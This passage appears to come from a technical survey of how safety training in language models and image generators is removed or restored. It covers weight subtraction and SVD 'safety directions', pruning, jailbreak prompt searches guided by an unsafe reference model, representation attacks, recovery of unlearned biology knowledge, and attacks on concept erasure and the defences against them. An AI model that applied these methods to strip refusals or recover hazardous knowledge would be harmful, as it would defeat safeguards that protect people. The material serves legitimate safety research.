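Subtraction and interpolation give the same model whenever λ = 1 − α. Setting α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 0 gives the checkpoint. A negative α goes past the checkpoint, much as emulated disalignment does with probabilities, and an α above 1 exaggerates the tuning. Subtraction produces models that interpolation can't only when it uses selected parts of D or a difference taken from another pair of models.

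To select parts of D, researchers use *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

D = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, v, the layer's input contains, and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, u, to the output. The singular values s give the sizes of the pieces, largest first. The first k pieces are the main directions of the difference, and together they are the closest approximation to D that k pieces can give. If the matrix U_k holds the first k output patterns, then P_k = U_kU_kᵀ is a *projection*. Multiplying any weight change by P_k keeps the part that acts along those patterns and discards the rest. (Auditors also inspect these directions for signs of what training changed.)

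For example, the difference could be the 2 by 2 matrix D = [0.3 0.1; 0.1 0.3], where the semicolon separates the rows. Its SVD has two pieces, [0.2 0.2; 0.2 0.2] and [0.1 −0.1; −0.1 0.1], with singular values 0.4 and 0.2.

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| Base | [1.0 0.5; 0.2 0.8] |
| Tuned | [1.3 0.6; 0.3 1.1] |
| Halfway between them | [1.15 0.55; 0.25 0.95] |
| Base plus the main direction only | [1.2 0.7; 0.4 1.0] |
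| Tuned minus the main direction | [1.1 0.4; 0.1 0.9] |

The main direction accounts for 80% of the difference, measured by the sum of squared entries.

For a single matrix, interpolating the weights interpolates the outputs exactly. A network has non-linear steps between its layers, so this may not hold for the whole model. Interpolation still tends to work when one model was trained from the other. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) found that models interpolated between a pretrained language model and its fine-tuned version still wrote good text.

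Subtracting all of D only returns the pre-safety checkpoint. An attacker therefore gains only if subtracting part of D can produce a model that complies like the checkpoint and keeps the tuned model's skill.

### What changes between the tuned model and the base model

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of Llama-2-7B from the base version to the chat version in 20 steps. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and searched the replies for refusal phrases. The refusal rate stayed the same close to the chat model, so a small step towards the base model did not undo the safety training. The base model's score is less reliable because, when given the chat model's prompt format, the base model repeated the system prompt, which the keyword search counted as a refusal.

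Peng, Chen and colleagues also moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. Refusals held steady up to a certain distance and then collapsed almost at once, whereas general ability declined gradually from the start. They call the region of steady refusals a *safety basin*. This difference could help an attacker, because a model just outside the basin may have stopped refusing while keeping most of its skill. The models still wrote fluent text there, but the keyword search used to detect refusals doesn't show whether a harmful reply would be useful.

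The basin is wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that an aligned model stayed safe over a much longer distance along the line joining it to its unaligned version than along directions that make it harmful. The harmful directions were almost perpendicular to this line, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. So moving back towards the base model is probably an inefficient way to remove refusals, and training a model to be harmful does not simply reverse its safety training.

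General ability may barely change along the line, at least on standard benchmarks. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) interpolated between a small base model and its instruction-tuned version and averaged the scores on six benchmarks. The base model scored 0.4141, the halfway model 0.4147 and the tuned model 0.4137. But the model has only 135 million parameters, and the test did not cover chat quality. Base and tuned models differ much more on long practical tasks, as Qin and colleagues' software repairs showed, and an attacker would need to know how quickly *that* skill disappears on the way to the base model.

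Another method is to replace some of the weights completely instead of interpolating all of them. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected matrices from a tuned model into its pre-safety checkpoint. Their main pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek reasoning model it came from, which differ only by one round of safety training on about 15,000 examples. They selected 100 harmful prompts that the tuned model refused and the checkpoint answered.

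Copying the attention weights, which carry information between tokens, produced 8 refusals, while copying the MLP weights, which process each token separately, produced 61. Copying the MLP weights also caused the model to refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. The second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. On three sets of 30 harmful prompts, its MLP weights produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, compared with 5, 0 and 0 for its attention weights. MLP layers hold most of a model's parameters, so part of the gap may reflect how much of the model each swap replaced.

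The effects of copying different layers are not simply additive. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, six blocks gave 64 refusals and all seven gave 61. They also single out layers 8 to 11, because a search for the most useful block selected that one first in all six tests. In two of those tests, however, the block only tied with others and was selected by a tie-break. One of these ties occurred because no block on its own had produced any refusals. On the 100 prompts, this block alone gave 13 refusals and the next best gave 11, so the evidence for a special role is weak.

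### Separating safety from instruction following

Like the log-probability ratio, the weight difference between a base model and a chat model mixes safety with everything else that post-training taught. *Chat Vector* (2023) subtracts the weights of the Llama-2 base model from those of Llama-2-chat and adds the difference to a Llama-2 model further pretrained in another language, to give that model both instruction following and human-preference training in one step. An attacker who subtracted the same difference would remove both.

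Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, point out that the usual training methods optimise helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a base model is the wrong thing to subtract if one wants only the safety part. Their method, RESTA, replaces the base model with a deliberately unaligned copy of the chat model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers, which removed much of its caution and left its other abilities largely intact. The *safety vector* is then

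V = W_chat − W_unaligned.

The chat model and the unaligned copy both follow instructions, so that ability mostly cancels out. The researchers use the vector for repair. If someone fine-tunes the chat model for a new task and it becomes less safe, they add a multiple of V to the new weights:

W_restored = W_fine-tuned + γV.

RESTA does not need the real pre-safety checkpoint. An attacker gains little from the method, because subtracting the vector V from the chat model just gives back the unaligned copy that the attacker had to train to compute V. The vector could be useful against a related model that the attacker doesn't want to train, but the paper doesn't test whether it transfers between models.

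It is also unclear whether V reverses the original safety training. A hundred examples of compliance may teach the model a shortcut, such as always starting to answer, and V would then remove that shortcut. The near-perpendicular directions in *AsFT* suggest that this happens to some extent.

### Does safety occupy a few directions?

If a few directions encoded only the effects of safety training, an attacker could delete them from the tuned model and keep its other abilities.

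Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *LoX* that the safety part of the weight difference lies in a few directions. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model with DPO on 65,600 examples from a dataset of helpful and harmless preferences, then took the SVD of the weight difference. Adding only the top six directions of each matrix back to the base model brought its attack success rate to within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. This shows that six directions per matrix are enough to create the refusals, but not that deleting them from the trained model would remove the refusals, since other directions might also produce them.

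*LSSF*, by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), makes the stronger claim that the safety directions are also separate from general ability. The method fine-tunes the safe model on 500 harmful answers to make a safety vector like RESTA's. It then runs 128 harmful questions and their refusals through the safe model, takes the SVD of each layer's outputs, and projects the safety vector onto the main directions, whose number varies by matrix.

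The researchers tested this on models they had fine-tuned to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, using data that also contained harmful examples.

| Model and repair | Sorting accuracy | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, CATQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no repair | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RESTA | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LSSF | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no repair | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
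| Qwen2.5-7B, RESTA | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LSSF | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On Llama, the whole safety vector ruined the model's accuracy, while the projected one did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RESTA because it used γ = 1, twice the value that Bhardwaj and colleagues chose. A second test avoids this problem. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of jailbreaks raised its refusals on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 81.7 to 35.0. When the researchers added only the projected part of that change to the original model, refusals still rose to 98% and the benchmark score was 81.9.

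That is a large effect, but the method keeps more directions than "low-rank" suggests. At one setting, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one matrix kept over 30% of its directions. The paper's mathematical argument for separateness also assumes much of its conclusion. The argument is that changes harmful to general ability cannot be among the main directions of the outputs because they don't affect safety. But SVD ranks directions by size, and a large direction may be unrelated to safety. The tests also didn't measure how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests.

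In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether safety subspaces are separate and did not find that they are. They used five pairs of base and aligned models from Llama and Qwen, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each pair, they computed the main directions of the weight difference between the two models. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change along those directions. As a control, they kept the part along the same number of random directions.

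The next table gives results for the mixture with half of the directions kept. Each cell shows accuracy on school mathematics, followed by a harm score from 1 to 5.

| Part of the new change kept | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 / 1.55 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.74 / 1.30 |
| Half, random directions | 0.52 / 1.68 | 0.64 / 1.57 | 0.75 / 1.48 |
| Half, main directions | 0.55 / 1.80 | 0.65 / 1.69 | 0.75 / 1.60 |
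| All | 0.60 / 2.16 | 0.73 / 1.99 | 0.81 / 1.96 |

In the two smaller models, the main directions accounted for more of both the mathematics and the harm than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training has a large effect in these directions, whatever it teaches. The 7-billion-parameter model fits this conclusion less well, because the main directions raised its harm score but helped its mathematics no more than random ones did. One such case, with differences of about a tenth of a point, is weak evidence of a safety direction.

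They also removed the part of the new change that lay along the main directions, as a defender would want to do. Mathematics performance fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harm fell at about the same rate. Finally, they measured how far the main directions of different changes overlap. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with the mathematics fine-tuning. This is evidence against safety having its own directions, because harmful fine-tuning should then share them with the original alignment training, whose behaviour it undoes. The results were similar when they replaced the aligned model with a base model trained only on safe answers, which should have given a purer safety difference.

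Both sides may be right about what they measured. *LoX* shows that a few directions are sufficient for refusals, but those directions could also affect other behavior. *LSSF* shows that one particular safety change, projected onto certain directions, does not affect general ability, while Ponkshe and colleagues show that other training also changes such directions. *LSSF* also took its directions from the model's outputs on harmful questions, whereas *LoX* and Ponkshe and colleagues took theirs from the weight difference. The smallest share Ponkshe and colleagues tested was 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a 4,096-wide matrix, compared with six in *LoX*.

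Researchers could resolve most of this by taking a single model, finding its safety directions by each method, and deleting them from the tuned weights one at a time, largest first. After each deletion they would measure refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and performance on long tasks. If refusals disappeared well before other abilities did, the compact view would be right in the sense that matters to an attacker. Until then, Ponkshe and colleagues' finding is the better guide to the difference between a base and a chat model, because they tested that difference with random controls and on more models.

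### Pruning individual weights

An SVD direction involves every weight in a matrix, so it could miss a mechanism that depends on scattered individual weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of each model and estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of those answers. They then set the weights with the largest estimated effects to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

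Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks that stopped the model from refusing. The model often wrote incoherent text instead. The models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless requests, such as those about personal finance. The same method could not remove factual knowledge as selectively, which suggests that the result is not just an artefact of the pruning.

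Orgad and colleagues then compared aligned models with their pretrained versions by pruning more and more weights and plotting the drop in harmful answers against the drop in factual accuracy. In the aligned models, harmful answers fell steeply while accuracy fell little. The trade-off was worse in the pretrained models, although Qwen's pretrained versions, which already refuse some requests, showed part of the same effect. Across successive Olmo 3 checkpoints, the separation between harmful answers and factual accuracy grew gradually. Up to and including SFT, it depended largely on refusals and vanished when the researchers disabled them, but from DPO onwards it remained even with refusals disabled.

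This suggests that alignment leaves a specific trace in the weights, at a finer scale than the main directions of the difference. That is compatible with the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, who looked for whole directions and studied what further training does along them. If alignment reorganises how a model produces harmful text, the base model's answer only approximates what the tuned model would say with its refusals switched off. But the pruning did not erase the underlying knowledge, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

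### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often weakens its refusals, even when the new data is harmless. Because the developer still has the safe version, they can use weight arithmetic to repair the refusals with little compute.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on instructions in three languages, on code and on mathematics. They tested the resulting models on CATQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of them. After LoRA fine-tuning the average rose to 33.6%, and adding half the safety vector lowered it to 13.2%. After full fine-tuning the rate was 22.2%, and adding the vector lowered it to 4.7%. The 100 questions used to make the unaligned copy came from CATQA, so a separate benchmark, HarmfulQA, is a fairer test. On HarmfulQA, adding the vector cut the rate from 18.2%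 to 5.9% after LoRA and from 10.6% to the original model's 1.5% after full fine-tuning. Task scores fell by an average of 2.4% of their value after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

An even simpler repair needs neither harmful data nor an unaligned copy. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) interpolates between the safe model and its fine-tuned version. Here the earlier checkpoint is safer, so moving back towards it restores refusals. The table gives attack success rates on the HEx-PHI benchmark, with task scores in brackets.

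| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, medical advice | 1.2% (0.52) | 38.9% (0.57) | 4.1% (0.57) |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 1.2% (0.61) | 14.8% (0.68) | 6.4% (0.69) |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 1.2% (0.72) | 11.7% (0.74) | 4.3% (0.75) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical advice | 5.9% (0.53) | 9.8% (0.57) | 1.9% (0.58) |
| Gemma-2B, medical advice | 3.0% (0.52) | 7.0% (0.55) | 4.6% (0.57) |

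The merged models kept all of the gain on the new task. They lost most of the added risk in the Llama models, but only about 60% of it in Gemma. Mixing the two models in roughly equal parts worked best. The safety basin is a plausible explanation. If refusals collapse at the basin's edge while skills change gradually, undoing half of the fine-tuning can bring the model back inside the basin and preserve most of what it learned. Farn and colleagues used only harmless training data, so merging may remove less of the risk from a model trained on harmful answers.

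These repairs work only if the person holding the fine-tuned model wants it to be safe. *LoX* instead has the developer strengthen the model before releasing it. Perin and colleagues added a further 1.25 times the six main directions of the weight difference to their aligned Llama-2 model, which moves it away from the base model, and then fine-tuned it as an attacker or an ordinary user might. LoX reduced the attack success rate from 63% to 9% after training on 100 openly harmful examples, and from 52% to 7% after training on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. For an attack that trains the model to take on an obedient new identity, the rate fell only from 84% to 42%. Accuracy on mathematics after fine-tuning hardly changed.

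The protection depends on the attacker starting from the strengthened model and using only fine-tuning. An attacker who also has the base model can subtract its weights, find the enlarged directions with the same SVD, and shrink them again, or can fine-tune the base model instead.

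## Matching internal representations to an unsafe reference model

An attacker can also change only the tuned model's input, not its weights. In *embedding alignment*, the attacker searches for a prompt that makes the tuned model's internal states, or its output probabilities, resemble those of a reference model without the safety training. The search usually requires the weights of both models, but the resulting prompt is text, so the attacker can also try it on models whose weights are private.

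### Why a reference guides the search better than a target sentence

Most automated prompt searches aim for a fixed target sentence. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly changes one token of the prompt to make the model more likely to begin its reply with words such as "Sure, here is". *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) explains why this often fails on well-trained models. The model may produce the opening and then refuse, so a failed attack scores as a near-perfect success. The search also tends to find prompts that contain part of the target sentence, which the model merely repeats. The choice of target words also matters a great deal. For one harmful request, Llama-3-8B gave the opening "Here" a probability of about 4 in a million and "Sure" about 8 in a quadrillion, so a search aimed at "Sure" starts much further from its target.

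Their alternative starts by having the reference model answer the plain request x, which gives a reply y of K tokens. The search then looks for a longer prompt x′, containing the request, that makes the tuned model match the reference all along that reply. It can compare output probabilities:

L_output(x′) = (1/K) Σᵢ KL( p_ref(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_tuned(· | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ),

or the activations h at some layer:

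L_activation(x′) = (1/K) Σᵢ ‖ h_tuned(x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − h_ref(x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖².

Both losses come from distillation. Ordinary distillation changes the student model's weights, whereas here only the prompt changes.

Suppose the reference model would open its response with "Here", "To" or "Sure" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The tuned model assigns them 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 and puts the rest on refusals. A new prompt raises "Here" to 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. A search aimed at "Sure" makes no progress with this prompt, but the KL loss falls from 3.08 to 1.15, so a search that minimizes KL loss keeps the prompt and builds on it. Comparing activations gives even more detail, because each token has thousands of them.

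The loss also covers tokens well beyond the opening, so a prompt that leads to a late refusal scores badly. A longer target sentence would also penalize late refusals, but it would require one exact wording. If the reference is a modified copy of the tuned model, the tuned model can probably be prompted to write the reference's replies.

### Fluent student-teacher redteaming

Thompson and Sklar made the reference model in *FLRT* by fine-tuning a copy of the tuned model with LoRA on 2,500 harmful answers, instead of using a pre-safety checkpoint. They call the result "toxified". For the activation loss, they trained only the first four layers of the copy and compared activations at a much later layer. They don't say why, but a likely reason is that the layers in between stay identical in the two models, which keeps the activations comparable.

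The full method still forces the first few tokens of the reply and uses the reference for the rest. It also penalises unnatural prompts, because defenders can filter out gibberish by its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The researchers tested the method on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. They first searched for a separate prompt for each request, then for a single prompt that would work on many. The second search used ten requests and the first three models in the table, and its figures are for requests it had not used.

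| Model | Separate prompt for each request | One prompt for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | 96.0% | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | 95.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 69% |
| GPT-4o | – | 12% |

On Llama-2-7B, the paper lists success rates of 56% for GCG and 67% for the best earlier method that produced readable prompts. The new method's improvement over these rates isn't due only to the reference model. The method also allows more kinds of edit and uses longer prompts, which improved the search on their own. In addition, the earlier papers measured success in different ways.

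The attacker gains little from a prompt that works on Llama-2, because the toxified copy already complies without one. The prompt is useful only if it works on a model the attacker doesn't have a copy of. The last three rows of the table show that prompts sometimes transfer to other models, but unreliably, even between two generations of Llama. The method is more useful to developers, who want to find weaknesses in the model their users will use. Finding a prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model cost less than a dollar. Thompson and Sklar point out that a developer may already have a helpful-only model, which could replace the toxified copy.

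### Later attacks on the same defences

The safety training of these models has since failed against simpler attacks. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful replies from 2% to about 91%. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 6% to 86%. The weakness therefore isn't limited to optimised prompts.

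Thompson and Sklar also mention *circuit breakers*, a defence that trains a model to disrupt the internal states found in successful jailbreaks. It did not withstand their method in their first experiments, but they report no figures, so this is weak evidence.

RMU, a leading unlearning method, trains the model to push its activations in a fixed direction when a dangerous topic comes up. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that this protects against GCG because the redirected activations hardly depend on the prompt's tokens, so GCG can't identify which token to change.

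Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, got round this with a search based on *FLRT*. It looks for text to place before the question that prevents the model from recognising the topic. They optimised this text on six questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned one did not, using the original to identify knowledge the unlearned model might still contain. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%, the unlearned model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original.

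They also matched the two models' internal states directly. At each layer they computed the average difference between the activations of the unlearned model and the original, then removed that direction as the unlearned model ran. Its accuracy rose to 64.7%, a complete recovery. The same procedure was less effective on a model trained with DPO to refuse such questions, which reached 50.7%. One direction per layer can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the unlearned model's weights. (Auditors use activation differences to look for hidden behaviour.)

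### A representation attack without an unsafe reference

Gong, Ran and colleagues also devised an attack that needs neither an unsafe model nor any harmful answers. Their self-supervised representation attack (SSRA) exploits the difference between how a tuned model represents harmful and harmless requests. It fine-tunes the model until its representations of harmful requests resemble its original representations of everyday questions. A second term in the loss keeps the representations of everyday questions from changing, which preserves the model's general ability.

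The attack raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 2% to as much as 83.3%, while average accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by only 1.1 percentage points. Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful replies reached 68%. An attacker who can change the weights can therefore remove most refusals without a reference model, by making the model treat every request as an ordinary one.

These rates can't be compared directly with those in *FLRT*, because SSRA changes the weights and was tested on different requests with a different judge. A reference model adds information about the answer itself, since it supplies a separate target for each token of each reply, while SSRA uses the same target for all harmful requests. A prompt search probably needs that detail more than fine-tuning does, because it has far less control over the model.

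Outside information also matters when a developer has tried to remove the harmful knowledge. Gong, Ran and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B-Chat with DINM, a method that replaces harmful knowledge with safe answers, and then attacked the result. Fine-tuning on ten harmful answers still produced harmful replies about 91% of the time, compared with only 27% for SSRA. After an unlearning method, the gap was smaller, at 95% and 73%. An attack that uses only the tuned model's own representations has less useful information once the developer has altered them.

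### Would a base model be a good reference?

An attacker using a base model would not need to make a toxified copy, but the base model would probably guide the search less well. It may continue a question with more questions instead of answering, which leaves nothing useful to imitate. It may also refuse, as the Qwen base model nearly always did in Peng and colleagues' tests, and so steer the search towards refusals. Even when it complies, the search would waste effort on making the tuned model copy the base model's format and tone, which perhaps no prompt can do.

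The squared distance between two models' activations is informative only if the same values represent roughly the same thing in both, and long post-training may have changed what they represent. The toxified copy in *FLRT* largely avoids this problem because most of its layers are unchanged. With a base model, the KL loss would be safer because it compares output probabilities, which always refer to the same tokens.

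An attacker might solve part of the problem by showing the base model several example answers before the request, since the two models don't have to receive the same prompt. An instruction-tuned checkpoint from before the safety training should work better, because it already answers in the right format. Researchers could test this by running the same search against one tuned model with each kind of reference and comparing the success rates on new requests.

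### Reviving erased concepts in image generators

For image generators, the original model is a natural reference. A *diffusion model* such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. *Concept erasure* modifies the model so that it no longer generates a particular thing, such as nudity or a painter's style. The original follows prompts at least as well as the erased copy and differs from it in little besides the erasure.

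Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, first have the original model draw an unwanted image from a prompt P. They add noise to the image (in compressed form) to get z, and search for a new prompt P′ that minimises

L(P′) = ‖ ε_original(z, P) − ε_erased(z, P′) ‖²,

where ε is the noise each model predicts. If the two predictions agree throughout the process, the erased model should draw much the same picture.

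This loss resembles the activation loss, but it compares predicted noise, which is the model's output. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai et al., 2023) derives a more general version of it from the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities of taking the same series of steps. Each step draws from a Gaussian centred on a value computed from the predicted noise. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance σ² is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², so the squared-distance loss and the KL loss coincide here.

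Chin and colleagues used only prompts that produced nudity with the original model but not with the protected model. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic detector found nudity in any of three images generated from the rewritten prompt. ESD, the first protection in the table, retrains the model's weights. The other three steer image generation without changing the weights.

| Search method | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt |
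|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens inserted into the prompt | 14.1% | 22.9% | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| Original model only (better of two methods) | 12.5% | 24.5% | 35.7% | 20.6% |
| Protected model only | 26.6% | 22.1% | 22.3% | 12.4% |
| Both models, entirely new prompt | 50.7% | 25.7% | 34.0% | 25.4% |
| Both models, tokens inserted into the prompt | 47.2% | 38.7% | 37.8% | 20.4% |

Using both models nearly doubles the success rate against ESD. Against SLD-Strong and the negative prompt, the better of the two versions gains only 2 to 5 points over a search with the original alone. Some of these protections also fail fairly often against random insertions, without any search.

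Turning SLD-Max's steering off during the search and back on for the test raised the success rate of entirely new prompts from 25.7% to 41.0%. With its steering off, SLD is the original model, so the search was for another prompt that would make that model produce the same picture. Comparing two models seems to matter most when the developer has changed the weights.

*Ring-A-Bell* requires no access to the protected model at all, only a text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. Hsu and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept and average the differences between their encodings:

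c = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(prompt i with the concept) − f(prompt i without it) ].

They add a multiple of c to the encoding of an ordinary prompt and search for words whose encoding is close to the result. On 95 nudity prompts, this raised the success rate from 12.6% to 35.8% against ESD and from 2.1% to 42.1% against SLD-Max. But the rate also rose from 52.6% to 93.7% on the original, unprotected Stable Diffusion. The new prompts evidently elicit the concept more strongly from any model, so only part of the gain comes from bypassing the erasure. The prompts and scoring differ from those in *Prompting4Debugging*, so the two papers' results can't be used to determine which attack is stronger.

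### Erasure designed to resist these attacks

A defender who holds the original model can run the same search first. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for the encoding c′ that affects the edited weights as the erased concept c affected the original ones:

minimise Σᵢ ‖ Wᵢ_new c′ − Wᵢ_old c ‖².

The sum runs over the matrices through which the text influences the image. The problem can be solved exactly, without a gradual search. The researchers then erase c′ as well and repeat the process, and the whole procedure takes about three seconds. A penalty on large c′ limits the damage to unrelated images. In 4,703 images generated from a set of inappropriate prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts with the original model, 186 with the erasure method the researchers started from, and 66 with their own method.

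*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder, until a second network can no longer tell prompts that contain an unwanted concept from similar prompts that don't. This leaves the image generator without the information it needs to draw the concept. Prompts from *Prompting4Debugging* produced nudity 86.4% of the time on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.2% of the time with TEA. For *Ring-A-Bell* prompts, the rate fell from 98.1% to zero. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA cut the rates from 47.1% to 10.7% and from 38.0% to 6.3%, respectively.

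Those prompts came from existing collections, so an attacker who searched against TEA itself might do better. Farashah and colleagues tested three attacks with full access to the model, though not the two-model search, and TEA had the lowest attack success rates of the methods they compared. TEA leaves the image-generating part of the model unchanged, so anyone who has the original text encoder can put it back and restore the original model.

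*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested *Prompting4Debugging* against six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting only explicit nudity, and found much lower success rates than the original paper reported. The attack succeeded 5.3% of the time against ESD, and against the other five methods it did worse than the unaltered prompts. This suggests that the search was not working properly, so the results are weak evidence about whether erasure has improved.

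Their own attack changes the erased model's weights. It trains the model to predict

u + η(p − u),

where p is the original model's prediction with the concept in the prompt and u its prediction with an empty prompt. Setting η to 1 copies the original, while a larger value exaggerates the concept, much as emulated disalignment goes past the pre-safety checkpoint. With η at 3, a few minutes of training raised the average nudity rate from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 7.6% to 50.5% on the newer FLUX.1-dev. The method requires the unerased model, so it is useful mainly as a test. Even then it is less conclusive than the recovery of unlearned biology knowledge, since the training could have taught the concept again from the original's predictions.

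## Training a tuned model back toward base behaviour

Thompson and Sklar's prompt search used losses from distillation but did not change the tuned model's weights. Someone who can change the weights can use ordinary distillation, with the base model as the teacher and the tuned model as the student.

### What the student copies

The attacker picks a set of texts, runs both models on them, and adjusts the tuned model to reduce

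L = average over all tokens of KL( p_base(· | text so far) ‖ p_tuned(· | text so far) ).

The training texts determine which behaviour comes back. Training on web pages reteaches the tuned model to continue a document, while training on harmful requests followed by the base model's replies teaches it to comply or refuse as often as the base model does.

Training the tuned model on harmful answers has a different result from distilling the base model into it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the base model would begin its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.4. The distillation loss is lowest when the tuned model gives the same two probabilities, whereas training on harmful answers that all begin with "Sure" pushes the probability of "Sure" towards 1. Distillation also copies the base model's tendency to drift off topic, while a model trained on harmful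 answers in chat format still works as an assistant.

Complete distillation would be pointless for an attacker who has the base model, since it would only produce a second copy. Selective distillation might be more useful. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes using it for the opposite purpose, to repair a model that has lost its safety training. The student learns from the original aligned model on harmful requests and from a frozen copy of itself on ordinary tasks, which preserves its skills. Replacing the aligned teacher with a base model might combine the base model's compliance with the tuned model's competence.

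None of the main studies of returning a model to base behaviour uses a base model's probabilities as the training target. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, because it trains one checkpoint on answers written by an earlier one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) only measure whether fine-tuning on other data brought a model closer to its base version. Jack Morris made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b behave like a base model by training it on web text, without a teacher model.

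### The elasticity argument

Ji and colleagues argue that tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, a property they call *elasticity*. It consists of *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution when a developer tries to align it, and *rebound*, an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction. Rebound is stronger in models that have had more alignment training.

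They treat a language model as a compression program. An efficient program uses fewer bits for more probable text. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress that text.

Now suppose that one model has to compress three datasets: a huge one from pretraining, a small one from alignment and a tiny new one from fine-tuning. Its capacity is limited, so it does best overall by favouring the largest. Ji and colleagues derive that as the new dataset grows, the model's fit to each of the older ones changes at a rate inversely proportional to its size:

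|D_pretrain| · ΔKL_pretrain ≈ |D_align| · ΔKL_align.

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and ΔKL is the change in the model's distance from that dataset. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the new data damages the alignment roughly 1,000 times as fast as it damages the pretrained behaviour. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull.

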